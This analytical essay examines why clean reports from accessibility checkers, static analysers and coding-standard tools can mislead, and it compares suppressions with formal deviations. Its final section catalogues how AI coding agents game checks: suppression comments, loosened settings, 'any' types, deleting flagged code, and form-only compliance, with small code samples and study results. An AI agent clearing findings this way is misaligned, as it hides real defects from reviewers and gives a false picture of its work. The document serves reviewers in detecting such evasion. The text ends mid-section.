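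More recent figures vary widely. *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites independent estimates that scanners with fixed rules reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real WCAG failures. *InterA11y* (2026) cites an analysis in which widely used checkers together covered only a sixth of WCAG's success criteria. Both can be true because a few kinds of error are very common. According to *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026), six categories account for 96% of the failures detected in WebAIM Million, a yearly automated survey of home pages. A tool that finds those errors reliably can detect a large share of all failures while covering little of the standard.

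A checker can have high precision but very low recall. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) introduces a system for finding failures people encounter when navigating a site, and compares it with three other checkers. Two of the researchers reviewed every report by hand.

| Checker | Reports | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| WAVE | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Checker based on an AI agent | 276 | 158 | 57% |
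| A11yLTLNav | 309 | 274 | 89% |

The problems Axe reported were almost always real. But the sites had at least 274 genuine failures of this kind, so Axe found at most about 6% of them. The low figure is unsurprising because Axe examines a page without working through it as a user would. A site owner who sees a clean report might not know about this limitation.

Some AI-based checkers are designed to cover more of WCAG, and their coverage needs the same scrutiny. The framework in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) has a separate agent for each of 40 success criteria, but its main evaluation includes known violations of only 15. For the other criteria, that evaluation can't show whether the agents detect violations.

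Even a tool that detected every WCAG failure would miss many of the problems that WCAG is meant to prevent. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* cites a study by Power and colleagues, which found that WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered. If the covered problems are about as easy to detect as other WCAG failures, a tool that finds 30% to 57% of failures would find about 15% to 30% of these users' problems. This estimate is rough, and WCAG has gained criteria since version 2.0, but it suggests that the share of users' problems WCAG leaves out may be as large as the share of WCAG failures the tool misses.

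All these figures describe tools running on pages whose authors were not trying to fool them. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, the web developer Manuel Matuzović deliberately makes a simple, accessible page steadily worse while keeping a score of 100 from Lighthouse, Google's page tester, which uses Axe's rules. He hides the content from screen readers, disables every key, removes the mouse pointer, blocks clicks and fades the text until it is almost invisible.

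By October 2021, Lighthouse had started to report two of these tricks, the hidden content and the faded text. Matuzović got around the first by making the links and form fields unreachable with the Tab key, and around the second by fading the page with a different style property. His page shows that a perfect score rules out very little, and that each new rule took little work to evade once he knew what it checked for. One page can't establish how often real sites with perfect scores are unusable, and probably few are this bad.

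### Security findings given to language models

Matuzović set out to evade the check. A similar gap can appear when a language model simply tries to clear its findings. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had three models write Python programs, with and without findings from two static analysers, Semgrep and Bandit. They then measured the security of the programs by other means, using three benchmarks:

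| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure of security | Analysers' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running application | The most frequent one contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model's judgement | Common, because the benchmark's makers selected tasks that produce them |

On SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model that wrote them. The analysers had low recall, flagging at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, 62.0% of all working programs were insecure, and the published figures imply that 61.5% of those without findings were too. A clean report therefore barely lowered the chance that a program was insecure.

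On BaxBench, the analysers flagged 32% of the exploitable applications that DeepSeek wrote, but they flagged harmless applications about as often. About 42% of the applications without findings were exploitable, compared with 39% of those with findings, so accepting only applications without findings would have been no better than choosing at random. Recall was much higher on RiskyPy, at 80% to 94%, but the benchmark's makers had kept only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution.

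The second result comes from giving the models the findings. Two of the methods stopped a model as soon as a finding appeared, deleted the affected code and gave the model the finding before it continued. Another two had the model revise a finished program repeatedly, one using Bandit's findings and the other using Semgrep's. Testing these four methods with three models on RiskyPy gave 12 comparisons with unguided programs. The share of programs that worked and had no findings rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to the independent judge, rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek. In one of these two, the first share rose by 47.0 points and the second by 11.9.

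Part of this gap comes from false positives. The judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure from the start, and removing a false positive from a secure program doesn't make it safer. When a finding interrupted one of the methods on RiskyPy, about a tenth of the time the finding disappeared but the program was still insecure, perhaps sometimes because of another weakness. The judge may also have missed some real improvements. It agreed with each of two experts on a little under three quarters of the 50 programs they labelled, and the experts agreed with each other on only 33. Such errors could hardly account for a difference as large as 47 points against 12.

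Many programs also lost their findings because they stopped working. When one method revised programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the smallest model, the share with findings fell from 74.0% to 1.4%. But 52.0% of the final programs had no findings and didn't work, so a check for findings alone would have accepted them.

The applications in BaxBench had to accept connections from outside their container to be usable, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 83 cases, the rule produced a finding and the application the model wrote without guidance had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases.

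Even a test with real attacks can mislead unless it also checks that the program works, because an application that nobody can reach is safe from attack. With one of the methods, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the researchers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

These experiments used Semgrep and Bandit, which mostly match patterns in the code. An analyser that follows data between functions might find more. The experiments were also limited to three small to medium-sized models that did not work as agents. When a rule flagged web requests that many of the tasks required, DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of cases. A stronger model might more reliably keep code despite such mistaken findings, but the results on BaxBench are a good reason to remove findings that conflict with the specification before a model receives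 them.

### Fewer findings without better code

A method that lets a model revise its program several times uses more computing than one that accepts the first attempt, so some of its gains may come from the extra attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) re-evaluates ten techniques on four models, comparing methods that make the same number of model calls. Two of the techniques are directly relevant to how far a clean report can be trusted.

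In the analyser loop, a model writes a program, receives up to three findings and revises the program. The system keeps the new version only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings. In sampling and ranking, the model writes four separate programs, and the system discards those that fail the example tests and picks the one with the fewest findings, weighted by importance. Both methods call the model four times.

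| Measure | Analyser loop compared with sampling and ranking |
|---|---|
| Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | 7.5 to 10.5 fewer |
| Security findings per 1,000 lines | 1.6 to 1.9 fewer |
| Model judge's score for readability and maintainability, from 1 to 5 | 0.17 to 0.54 lower |
| Human rating for the same qualities, from 1 to 5 | 0.14 lower, with a margin of error of about 0.26 |
| Security tests and attacks on working programs | No clear difference |

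The ranges cover the four models. With every model, the loop's code had fewer findings but a lower score from the judge. The findings come from SonarQube, which imports reports from the same analysers that guided the loop, so the loop was built to improve this measure.

A second judge from a different company also scored the loop's code clearly lower for three of the four models. The human ratings were less negative, and the difference between them was within the margin of error. They therefore don't establish that the loop made the code worse, but they also give no sign that removing all those findings made it better. Training a model to avoid findings had a similar result, and almost all the clear gains were in the analysers' own counts.

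Both methods in the table use an analyser, so the comparison doesn't show that analysers are useless. Across all the rated programs, those with fewer maintainability findings tended to get much better human ratings (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect match). The number of findings was therefore a good sign of quality in general, but it became a worse one when a model worked directly on reducing it, presumably because some of the model's edits removed the finding without fixing the underlying problem.

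Kadam also checked whether the loop made programs less correct. On HumanEval+, an older set of short programming tasks, the pass rate on hidden tests was up to 9.9 percentage points lower for the loop's programs than for the models' first attempts, even though every revision had to pass the example tests. The loss didn't appear on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. The contest results seem more trustworthy because the older tasks have probably leaked into the training data. However, a loss of less than about six points could have gone undetected in the contest results.

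### Whether MISRA violations predict faults

Ratings and security tests give only indirect evidence of what happens when people use a program. Many coding standards exist partly to prevent faults, so one way to test them is to check whether violations occur where faults later turn up. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) did this for the 2004 edition of MISRA C.

Boogerd and Moonen studied 214 versions of the software for a small device that let phones receive television. The company, NXP, had recorded which lines its programmers changed to fix each fault, so the researchers could check whether those lines had contained violations. The project hadn't followed any coding standard, which helped the study because programmers following one would have removed the violations before the researchers could compare them with the faults.

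The relation between rule violations and faults depended on the stage of the project. While the programmers were mainly adding features, no rule showed a significant relation. Later, when they concentrated on fixing faults, many rules showed a positive relation. A few showed a negative one, with fewer faults in versions that had more violations.

Boogerd and Moonen's *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009) repeated the work on a larger television project. In this project, 30% of the lines contained a violation, and one rule accounted for 83% of all violations. Releases with more violations per line did not have more faults overall, but violations of 10 individual rules did predict where the faults were.

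A rule counted as a predictor only if it did better than chance. Suppose 5% of all lines in a project are involved in a fault at some point. A random selection of 200 lines will include about 10 faulty ones, so finding 11 among the 200 lines a rule marks does not show that the rule beats chance. Without this comparison, a rule with many violations can look successful just because it marks so much of the code.

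Boogerd and Moonen also warn that enforcing a poor rule can do harm, because every edit has some chance of introducing a new fault. In the 1,000-place example, suppose the contractor edits all 59 reported places, including the 19 false positives, and each edit has a 5% chance of creating a fault. The edits then add about three faults. If one in ten violations would have led to a fault, repairing the 40 real violations prevents four, and the work ends up slightly better. If only one in fifty would have, the repairs prevent less than one fault and the work ends up worse, even though the contractor was honest and the report is clean.

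Next, in *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (2009), they used the histories of three industrial projects to decide which rules each project should follow and to rank the violations. MISRA has revised its guidelines several times since, so the 10 rules matter less today than the method, which a company can still use if its records link each fault to the lines that fixed it.

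The studies counted a violation as useful only if programmers later changed that line to fix a recorded fault. This excludes faults that nobody reported. Some rules are also meant to make code easier to maintain or to move to another machine, and they could do that well without predicting any faults. The results are therefore good evidence that the total number of violations is a poor guide to reliability, but weaker evidence that any particular rule is worthless.

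### A credential removed but still valid

A clause's purpose may also depend on something the check can't examine. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks web projects against 50 rules before they go live. It accepts a repair only if the check that reported the problem now passes. This sensible precaution rejected 25 of the 237 fixes reported as applied in a run over 23 sample projects.

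Some of the rules forbid credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in a project's saved history. Anyone who can read the history can copy the credential, so deleting it from the current files isn't enough. In three trials, a coding agent rewrote the commit that contained such a credential, and the check passed. The researchers inspected the projects and confirmed that the credential was gone from both the files and the history.

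But nobody replaced the key at the company that had issued it, so any copy made earlier would still have worked. Khalid and colleagues call these fixes "complete in the repository and incomplete operationally".

This was not a false negative in the usual sense, since the agent didn't silence anything and the check correctly found no credential in the history. A check with perfect precision and recall would also have passed the repository, because the rule covers the repository and the danger lies partly outside it. The clean history may make things worse, since a reviewer who sees no trace of the key has no reason to ask whether anyone replaced it. A better procedure would keep the finding open until the provider's system rejects the old key, which a program can test if it has permission.

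On its first full run on a real project, an early version of ProdPilot raised the project's score against the rules but left the project unable to start. Its automatic repairs had inserted the same content repeatedly and relied on undeclared packages. The developers corrected the repairs and added a step to reverse any change that makes a previously passing rule fail.

### Whether a partial check is worth running

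People who build these tools can fairly reply that a check can be useful without finding every violation. In the 1,000-place example, violations fall from 50 to 10 if the contractor fixes all the real findings, and to 30 if the contractor fixes half and silences the rest. Reading all 59 findings takes about five hours, at five minutes each.

There is good evidence that partial checks lead to real repairs. The UK government tests public sector websites with both automated and manual checks. Civil Service World's *Government testing identifies accessibility issues on 99% of public sector websites* reports that, within 12 weeks of hearing about the problems, 59% of the organisations had fixed them or at least set out a short-term plan to do so. That figure includes organisations that had only made plans, but it seems unlikely that all of them would have acted without the tests.

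Lunghi and colleagues' results also support the reply in some cases. The better of their two new methods raised the share of DeepSeek's programs on RiskyPy that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Some rules did especially well, such as the one for replacing Python's standard tool for reading XML files with a safer version, which is usually a small change. In 99 cases with DeepSeek, following this rule turned an insecure program into a secure, working one 30 times and broke a working program twice. However, the share reached 63.5% when the model criticised its own code without any analyser, so much of the overall gain may come from giving the model another chance to revise.

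The reply depends on repairs doing more good than harm, which varies with the model making them. Across all the rules and benchmarks, DeepSeek solved 64 cases and broke 32 using the analyser's guidance, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 1 and broke 24 using the same guidance. These counts may overstate the damage, since a program with several findings counts once for each rule, but the guidance clearly did more harm than good for the weaker model.

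It also depends on what else happens to the work. Suppose that without the automated check, a human reviewer would find 60% of the 50 violations, and the contractor would repair those. Suppose also that the reviewer would find 60% of any violations that remain after an automated check.

| Procedure | Violations left |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 20 |
| Check only, with all real findings repaired | 10 |
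| Check only, with half of the real findings silenced | 30 |
| Check with half silenced, followed by human review | 12 |

The check helps as long as the review still takes place. (The last figure is a little optimistic, because the violations that a program misses may also be harder for people to find.) If a company drops the review because the report is clean, the result depends on whether the contractor fixed the reported problems or just silenced the warnings, and the company can't tell which from the report.

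If the check had the same recall as the analysers had on SecEvalPlus, even honest repairs would leave 47 of the 50 violations. A company that relied on this check alone would have 27 more violations than one that relied on the reviewer. The check alone would match the reviewer only if its recall multiplied by the share of real findings repaired reached 60%. That is impossible if the contractor silences half of the real findings, because even a check with perfect recall would then remove only 50% of the violations.

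## Granting exceptions: suppressed findings and approved deviations

A contractor who suppresses real findings leaves faulty work behind, but a check that nobody may suppress is also unworkable, because some findings are wrong and obeying them can break good code. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives an example from a Java project. The analyser SonarQube reported that a private field was unused, and its documentation advised deleting such fields. But a library called Lombok was generating code that relied on the field, so deleting it would have broken the program. Suppressing the finding was the sensible response until a later version of SonarQube recognised the pattern.

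Old code also needs exceptions because repairing it can introduce faults. MISRA accepts that for code with a proven track record, this risk can outweigh the benefit of compliance.

Complying with a clause can also defeat its purpose. MISRA C is meant to make programs safer, and some of its guidelines forbid code that can never run, which is often a sign of a mistake. But a careful programmer may want a brake controller to shut down if a sensor reading falls outside its possible range. If an analyser can prove that the reading never leaves that range, the shutdown code counts as unreachable, although it might still help if a hardware fault corrupted the memory. MISRA acknowledges that such guidelines can make some defensive measures impossible.

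### How far a suppression reaches

Suppressions vary in how much code and how many rules they cover. The examples below come from Pylint, SonarQube and Oxlint, a JavaScript linter. Oxc's *Inline ignore comments* lists Oxlint's suppression options.

| Code covered | Rules covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One line | One | `# pylint: disable=unused-import` at the end of the line |
| One line | All | `//NOSONAR` |
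| A method or class | One | `@SuppressWarnings("java:S1068")` |
| The rest of the file | One | `/* oxlint-disable no-console */` |
| The rest of the file | All | `/* oxlint-disable */` |
| The whole project | One or more | An entry in the settings file |

Joos and colleagues preferred `//NOSONAR` to a class annotation for their own tool, because the annotation also hides any violations of the rule that programmers add to the class later. But `//NOSONAR` hides every finding on its line, so if someone later edits that line to put user text into a database command, the security finding will be hidden too. Where a tool allows it, a comment that suppresses one named rule on one line avoids both problems.

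Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, measured how often suppressions hide later findings. They followed 1,537 suppressions across versions of Python projects and found 59 that came to hide more findings than before, at least 184 in all. In one test file, a comment on line 15 switched off Pylint's rule against using another class's internal parts. The comment hid three findings at first, but programmers later added 56 more violations between lines 279 and 1,680, and Pylint reported none of them.

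Those 56 may have been harmless, since tests often need access to the internals of the code they test. But nobody had to decide whether they were, and a programmer working on line 1,680 would have had little reason to look at line 15. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person added the suppression and a different person made the change whose warning it later hid. The two changes were 231 days apart on average.

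Wide suppressions caused most of the trouble:

| Scope | Suppressions in the latest code studied | Cases of hiding later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1,027 | 4 |
| Block | 674 | 18 |
| Function | 61 | 1 |
| Class | 7 | 2 |
| File | 104 | 34 |

Whole-file suppressions made up 6% of the total but 58% of the cases. The two columns don't cover exactly the same suppressions, so the comparison is rough, but this mismatch could hardly explain such a large difference.

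Only about 4% of the suppressions were counted as hiding later findings, but the true figure is probably higher. The method compares totals, so it misses cases where a new finding replaces an old one. It also leaves out settings files, the broadest form of suppression, which 26 of the 46 projects in the wider study used to filter findings.

### What developers suppress, and why

Those 46 projects are popular open-source programs that use Pylint. Together they contained 7,357 suppressions, or about one for every 900 lines of code. Fourteen of the projects had none, while one had 3,200.

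Hu and colleagues examined ten of the projects in detail and found that 50.8% of their suppressions had no effect on any finding. Some were comments that programmers had left in place after fixing the code. Another 99 used a rule name that Pylint's developers had since changed.

Of the 59 suppressions that hid later findings, 6 had previously hidden nothing, so a suppression with no effect is not necessarily harmless. In one project, a programmer replaced the base class of a web request handler without changing the handler's own code. One of the handler's functions did not match the new class, and an old suppression comment hid the mismatch.

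Hu and colleagues studied why developers suppress findings by combining evidence from the Python projects with reports by students, who had to justify every finding they left unfixed. Across both groups, the most common reason was a false positive (34.4%), followed by a deliberate decision not to fix a correct finding (26.8%) and unsuitable settings (21.1%). The combined figures are a little misleading, because all the cases of unsuitable settings came from the students. Many of the students' false positives also came from the same problem, a parser that couldn't handle a newer JavaScript feature.

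In the Python projects, developers agreed with the finding but chose not to act in 100 of 206 cases, while 63 were false positives. Most of the 100 concerned coding conventions, and in another 26 the developers thought the repair wasn't worth the effort. So when experienced programmers suppress a finding, the code often does break the rule. A reviewer who assumes that most suppressions correct the tool's mistakes will be too generous.

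These figures come from only 33 sets of changes, partly because the reasons were hard to recover. The researchers inspected 113 suppressions along with the surrounding code, the commit messages and any related discussion, and still could not explain 36 of them. They also wrote to 35 developers, and 11 replied.

### Deviations, variances and alternative solutions

Industries with more at stake record the reason for an exception when they grant it. MISRA calls a documented and approved exception a deviation, and whether a project may have one depends on the guideline's category. No project may deviate from a mandatory guideline. A project needs a deviation to violate a required guideline, but for an advisory one it only has to identify the violations. The customer and supplier can agree at the outset to treat a guideline more strictly. They can also drop an advisory guideline if they write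 down why, but they can't relax a required one.

A deviation record identifies the guideline, the circumstances in which breaking it is acceptable, the reason, the background and any precautions. It must also let a reviewer find every place in the code that relies on the deviation. A designated technical authority must approve each deviation, but may not do so merely for the developer's convenience or when a reasonable alternative would avoid the violation. Acceptable grounds include better overall quality, access to hardware that standard C can't reach, and difficulties with code from outside the project.

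MISRA's sample deviation record illustrates the work involved. A car's software has to multiply two 16-bit numbers about 10,000 times a second. Under Rule 10.6, a compiler quirk makes each multiplication take up to 100 processor cycles. Breaking the rule gives the same answer in one cycle. The slower version would miss a deadline and put the car's emissions target at risk. The team leader considers a faster clock, another processor, another compiler and a rewritten library routine, and explains why each is unsuitable. The engineering director signs the record four weeks later. The code then disables the Rule 10.6 check within a single expression and re-enables it immediately afterwards.

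In the sample, the record's number is D_00102, but the comment in the code refers to R_00102, so anyone searching the code for the record's number would miss the comment. A program could catch this error by comparing the numbers in the code with the list of approved records.

Writing a full record for every exception would take a lot of expert time. MISRA therefore lets projects prepare deviation permits, which describe a common situation and the conditions for breaking a guideline in it. The sample permit for the multiplication covers only multiplying two 16-bit numbers. MISRA published its own set of permits in 2021. A permit supplies much of the text, but each project must still approve its own deviation. A false positive needs no deviation because the code complies, but a qualified person must still approve a record of why the tool is wrong.

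Building codes distinguish between meeting a requirement in another way and getting relief from it. In British Columbia, designers can follow the code's acceptable solutions or propose an alternative solution. The City of North Vancouver's *Alternative Solutions Bulletin* (2013) explains that an alternative must perform at least as well as those solutions in the areas that the relevant objectives and functional statements define.

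Suppose an old building has an exit stair that is slightly too narrow, and the designer proposes sprinklers and an earlier alarm instead of a new stair. The designer has to show that people would reach safety at least as reliably as they would with a new stair. Under the provincial rules in BC Publications (2018), the documents must also cover any special maintenance that the alternative depends on. Here that would include maintaining the sprinklers, since they help compensate for the narrow stair.

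The designer also needs to know what level of performance to match. In *Summary of a Code Analysis of the National Building Code*, Calder, Girault and colleagues (2025) report that many Canadian provisions for houses and small buildings are based on precedent, and that the performance they achieve is not well known. This makes it hard for officials to tell whether an alternative is good enough.

The US model codes also let an official modify a requirement for an individual building. ICC's *BCAC ADM Item 7* (2023), a proposal to revise the wording, would require the official to find a special reason why strict compliance is impractical. The modification must also be consistent with the code's intent and not reduce safety or accessibility, and the official must keep a written record. In flood areas, the variance must be the minimum necessary, and the applicant receives written notice of the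 added danger and the higher cost of insurance. Officials may also issue temporary rules around a natural disaster, for example so that displaced families can sleep in a school gymnasium, but these rules must have start and end dates.

Officials can't avoid the procedure by reinterpreting a clause. ICC's *2024 International Building Code* (2024) lets them interpret its requirements but not waive them in doing so.

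An ordinary comment in the code has almost none of these safeguards:

| | Inline comment | MISRA deviation | Modification under the US proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Optional | Required, on accepted grounds | A special reason that makes strict compliance impractical |
| Approver | None, unless a reviewer notices it | A designated technical authority | The building official |
| Limit | Whatever code it covers, including later additions | Described circumstances and traceable locations | The individual case |
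| Expiry | None | None required | Only for disaster rules |

The lack of an expiry date is less serious for a building than for code, since a stair normally stays the same from one year to the next, while code may change every week. But a date isn't always the best limit for code. The deviation for the multiplication should end when the project changes its compiler, whenever that happens, so the record should name that event.

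### Tools that govern suppressions

Exceptions are easiest to grant in bulk for old code. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* describes how this JavaScript linter records the number of existing violations of each rule in each file. If a file had two violations when the team turned on the rule, ESLint reports nothing unless the count rises above two. If there are five, it reports all five, because the recorded number doesn't identify which three are new.

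This is convenient, but a count doesn't show which violations were suppressed. If a programmer fixes one old violation and adds a new one, the total is still two and the build passes. If the programmer only fixes one, ESLint warns that the stored number is out of date, but a new violation can still pass until somebody updates the number. Anyone can also run the command again and store a higher number. Changes to this file therefore need the same approval as any other suppression.

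A project can also require a reason for each suppression. An add-on for ESLint rejects suppression comments that have no explanation, and Clippy, a linter for the programming language Rust, has a similar rule. Neither rule checks whether the explanation is any good, so "needed for the build" will pass. Requiring the number of an approved record is stricter, because a program can look up the record and check who approved it.

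Pylint and Oxlint can both report suppression comments that no longer suppress anything, but they leave this report off by default. About half the suppressions in the ten Python projects had no effect, so turning the report on is probably the easiest improvement available.

Some languages build the same idea into the suppression itself. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks data types, the comment `@ts-expect-error` hides an error on the next line and produces an error if there is nothing to hide, so programmers find out when the comment is no longer needed. But the comment doesn't name the error it expects, so a different type error on the same line would keep it in place. Rust's `expect` instruction avoids this by naming the rule.

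For some rules, even a well-explained suppression is too dangerous to leave to one programmer. *Suppressions of Suppressions* (Abramov, 2025) describes a lint rule at Facebook that reported attempts to suppress certain other rules. Abramov points out that a programmer can suppress that rule too. The project can then refuse to merge any such double suppression until the team responsible for the site approves it, or require a link to a ticket that explains it.

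Rust lets programmers block exceptions to a rule. Setting the rule to "deny" makes a violation an error, but code further down can still switch the rule off. If the rule is set to "forbid", the compiler rejects any attempt to switch it off. For instance, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a program bans sections in which the programmer takes over responsibility for some of the language's memory protections. Someone could still delete the line, but a reviewer can watch one line much more easily than every file in the project. "Forbid" suits only rules with very few false positives, because otherwise programmers will have to rewrite correct code in strange ways.

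### Suppressions written by agents

An AI agent can also suppress findings for good reasons. CodeCureAgent, which Joos and colleagues built, handles SonarQube findings in Java programs. For each finding, the agent reads the rule's documentation and the relevant code, then assesses whether the finding is correct, whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a repair would break something. It then decides whether to repair the code or suppress the finding.

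Every change must pass three checks: the project builds, a new analysis shows that the finding is gone and no others have appeared, and the project's tests pass. If a change fails a check, the agent receives the error and tries again.

In a trial on 1,000 findings from 106 projects, the agent judged 304 (30.4%) to be false positives and suppressed them. In all, 968 of its changes passed the gate. One of the researchers inspected 291 cases by hand, one for each rule in the sample, and considered the whole result correct in 86.3%.

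The gate was useful for repairs. Without it, 249 of the 1,000 changes would have gone through despite failing at least one of its checks. But it let through 303 of the 304 suppressions, and passing is very weak evidence that a suppression was justified. A comment doesn't change how the program runs, so the project will normally still build and pass its tests, and the comment's only function is to remove the finding. In the sample inspected by hand, 19 of the 100 findings that the agent had called false positives were valid.

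If the same rate held for all 304, the agent silenced about 58 valid findings. The real number could be quite different, because the sample gave every rule equal weight. The trial used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Joos and colleagues regard these errors as missed repairs, which are less harmful than unwanted changes to the program. That is true of the program's immediate behaviour, but suppression also removes the finding from the report, where it would normally stay and somebody might deal with it later.

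Their category of false positives is also broader than usual, because it includes warnings about rules that developers broke on purpose. In one case, SonarQube correctly reported that a function passed two version numbers in reverse order, but the reversal was deliberate because the function was meant to give the opposite answer to the function it called. The agent's suppression was sensible and included a short explanation. Under a procedure like MISRA's, though, it might need a deviation instead of a note that the tool was wrong.

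A team could still save most of the review time by having the agent propose suppressions for a person to approve. Reading 304 proposals at five minutes each would take about 25 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 findings.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) uses suppressions partly to flag code for human review. The system adds type information to old JavaScript programs so that the TypeScript compiler can check them. After every edit, it compares the resulting program with the original and alerts the agent if the behaviour has changed. When the agent can't resolve an error without changing the program's behaviour, it adds a `@ts-expect-error` comment that marks the place as a bug for human review or explains why the code is valid.

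On two business programs with 81,000 lines of code, the agents dealt with all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25. They did so with 409 suppressions, of which Pohle considered 383 necessary and 26 avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent had suppressed an error in several places instead of dealing with its single source. A report of zero errors would therefore make these programs look much better than they are. The suppressions are still useful because the compiler can now report new errors without burying them among old ones, but the marked bugs still need to be fixed.

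### A test for exceptions

The formal procedures suggest some questions that a reviewer can ask about even a one-line suppression:

1. Would the reason still make sense if the check didn't exist?
2. What fact does the reason depend on, and can the reviewer verify it?
3. How does the work achieve the clause's purpose without complying?
4. Is there a reasonable way to comply?
5. Does the suppression cover anything that the reason doesn't?

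The first question catches the most obvious evasions, because it requires a fact about the program, such as "the compiler makes this multiplication too slow", and "the build was failing" is only a fact about the check. The second matters more when an agent writes the suppression, since the agent can produce a plausible explanation as easily as the comment. To answer the third, the reviewer has to know why the clause exists. Bagnara and Hill classify MISRA guidelines by rationale, partly to help in choosing between compliance and deviation.

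A false positive passes the third question because the work does comply. Old code usually fails it, because its violations are left in place to avoid the cost of repair or the risk of new faults, not because they serve the clause's purpose. That can be a good reason to wait, but the project should list these violations separately from its approved deviations and make somebody responsible for reducing them.

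A request made in good faith can also fail. Suppose the contractor for the payment service wants an exception to the complexity limit of 10 for a function that handles each of the bank's 30 error codes in a separate branch, which gives it a complexity of 31. The contractor explains that splitting it into four functions would make it harder to compare with the bank's list. This reason has nothing to do with the check, the reviewer can confirm it by reading the function, and it fits the limit's purpose of keeping code easy to follow. The suppression also names one rule and covers one function. But the reviewer should still refuse the exception and ask for a table that lists each code beside the action to take. The table would be even easier to compare with the bank's list, and the function that reads it would need hardly any branches.

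## How AI agents clear findings without complying

An AI agent told to clear a linter's findings might not ask for an exception, as the contractor did to keep a function with 30 branches. It can repair the code, but it can also remove a finding with edits that leave the rule broken or defeat its purpose.

### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | What appears in the change |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the finding | A new comment beside code that otherwise stays the same |
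| Switching off or loosening the rule | A new line in a settings file |
| Accepting any type | `any` or `Any` in place of a precise type |
| Deleting the flagged work | Removed lines with nothing elsewhere to replace them |
| Complying in form only | New code or text that looks like a repair |

The same edits can be legitimate. Some suppressions are justified, and deleting an unused function is usually the right fix. A reviewer has to check whether the rule applied and whether the work now achieves the rule's purpose.

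**Suppression.** Ruff has a rule against error handlers that catch every kind of error. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, the documentation of this rule, advises catching only the errors that the programmer expects. In the payment service, an agent could clear the finding like this:

```python
try:
    send_receipt(order)
except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001
    pass
```

The comment switches the rule off for that line. The handler is presumably meant to let a payment go through when the mail server is down. But it also catches the error from a misspelt name inside `send_receipt`, so customers could stop getting receipts without anyone at the company noticing. A fix would catch the mail server's error instead of `Exception`.

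**Loosening the rule.** A single setting can hide one kind of error throughout a project:

```js
diagnostics: { ignoreCodes: [6137] }
```

This line comes from *Mid-Harness* (2026), which describes a way of choosing between an agent's possible next actions. A TypeScript error came from a test file the agent could not modify. Two of the candidate actions tried to make the test tool ignore the error, and the verifier scored this one 9 and the other 3 because only this one used a valid setting. Agents can also weaken the build itself. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents remove tests, skip the lint step, or add `|| true` to a command so that it reports success even when it fails.

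**Accepting any type.** In TypeScript, `any` tells the compiler to accept every value and stop checking how the code uses it.

```typescript
function refund(order: any) {
    return order.totl * 0.9;
}
```

The programmer typed `totl` instead of `total`. With the precise type `Order`, the compiler would report that an order has no field called `totl`. Changing the type to `any` removes the error message, but the typo remains and the function returns "not a number" for every refund.

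**Deletion.** Suppose the project forbids its data definitions from importing anything from the service layer, and one of them imports the limit on refunds. The minus signs mark the lines that an agent removed:

```diff
-from app.services.limits import max_refund
 class Refund(Schema):
     amount: int
-    @validator("amount")
-    def within_limit(cls, amount):
-        return at_most(amount, max_refund())
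```

The forbidden import is gone and the program still runs, but it now accepts refunds of any size. A correct fix would move the validator, the function that enforces the refund limit, into the service layer, where it can read the limit without a forbidden import. A reviewer who sees only removed lines should therefore check that the program still enforces the limit somewhere.

**Formal compliance.** The company's standard requires a description of every public function.

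```python
def settle(batch):
    """Settle the batch."""
```

This description repeats the function's name, so the next programmer still doesn't know whether calling the function twice pays everyone twice. A check that only looks for a description might also accept an empty one. The dynamic import similarly gets past the layering rule without complying with it. A program can search a change for new suppression comments or for the word `any`, but it can't easily tell this description from a useful one.

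### Fixed or deleted

The best measurements concern deletion. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) prepared 30 pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or reject) for ten open-source projects. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct. Most of the defects broke one of the project's own rules. For example, a data-layer file imported part of the web layer, or a new command lacked the test that the project requires.

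Claude Code worked on each pull request five times with each of three models: Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (the largest). In some runs the agent worked alone and was told to review the change, fix any problems the change introduced and keep the edits small. In other runs it had to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure also reports when an agent removes a file that the pull request added, and Wynter repeated the experiment with that check turned off.

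The table gives the results for the 25 defective pull requests, with 125 runs in each row. "Defect gone" counts every run that ended without the planted defects. "Feature removed" counts the runs among these in which a file that the pull request added, or the code in it, was also gone. A working repair also had to compile and keep the feature.

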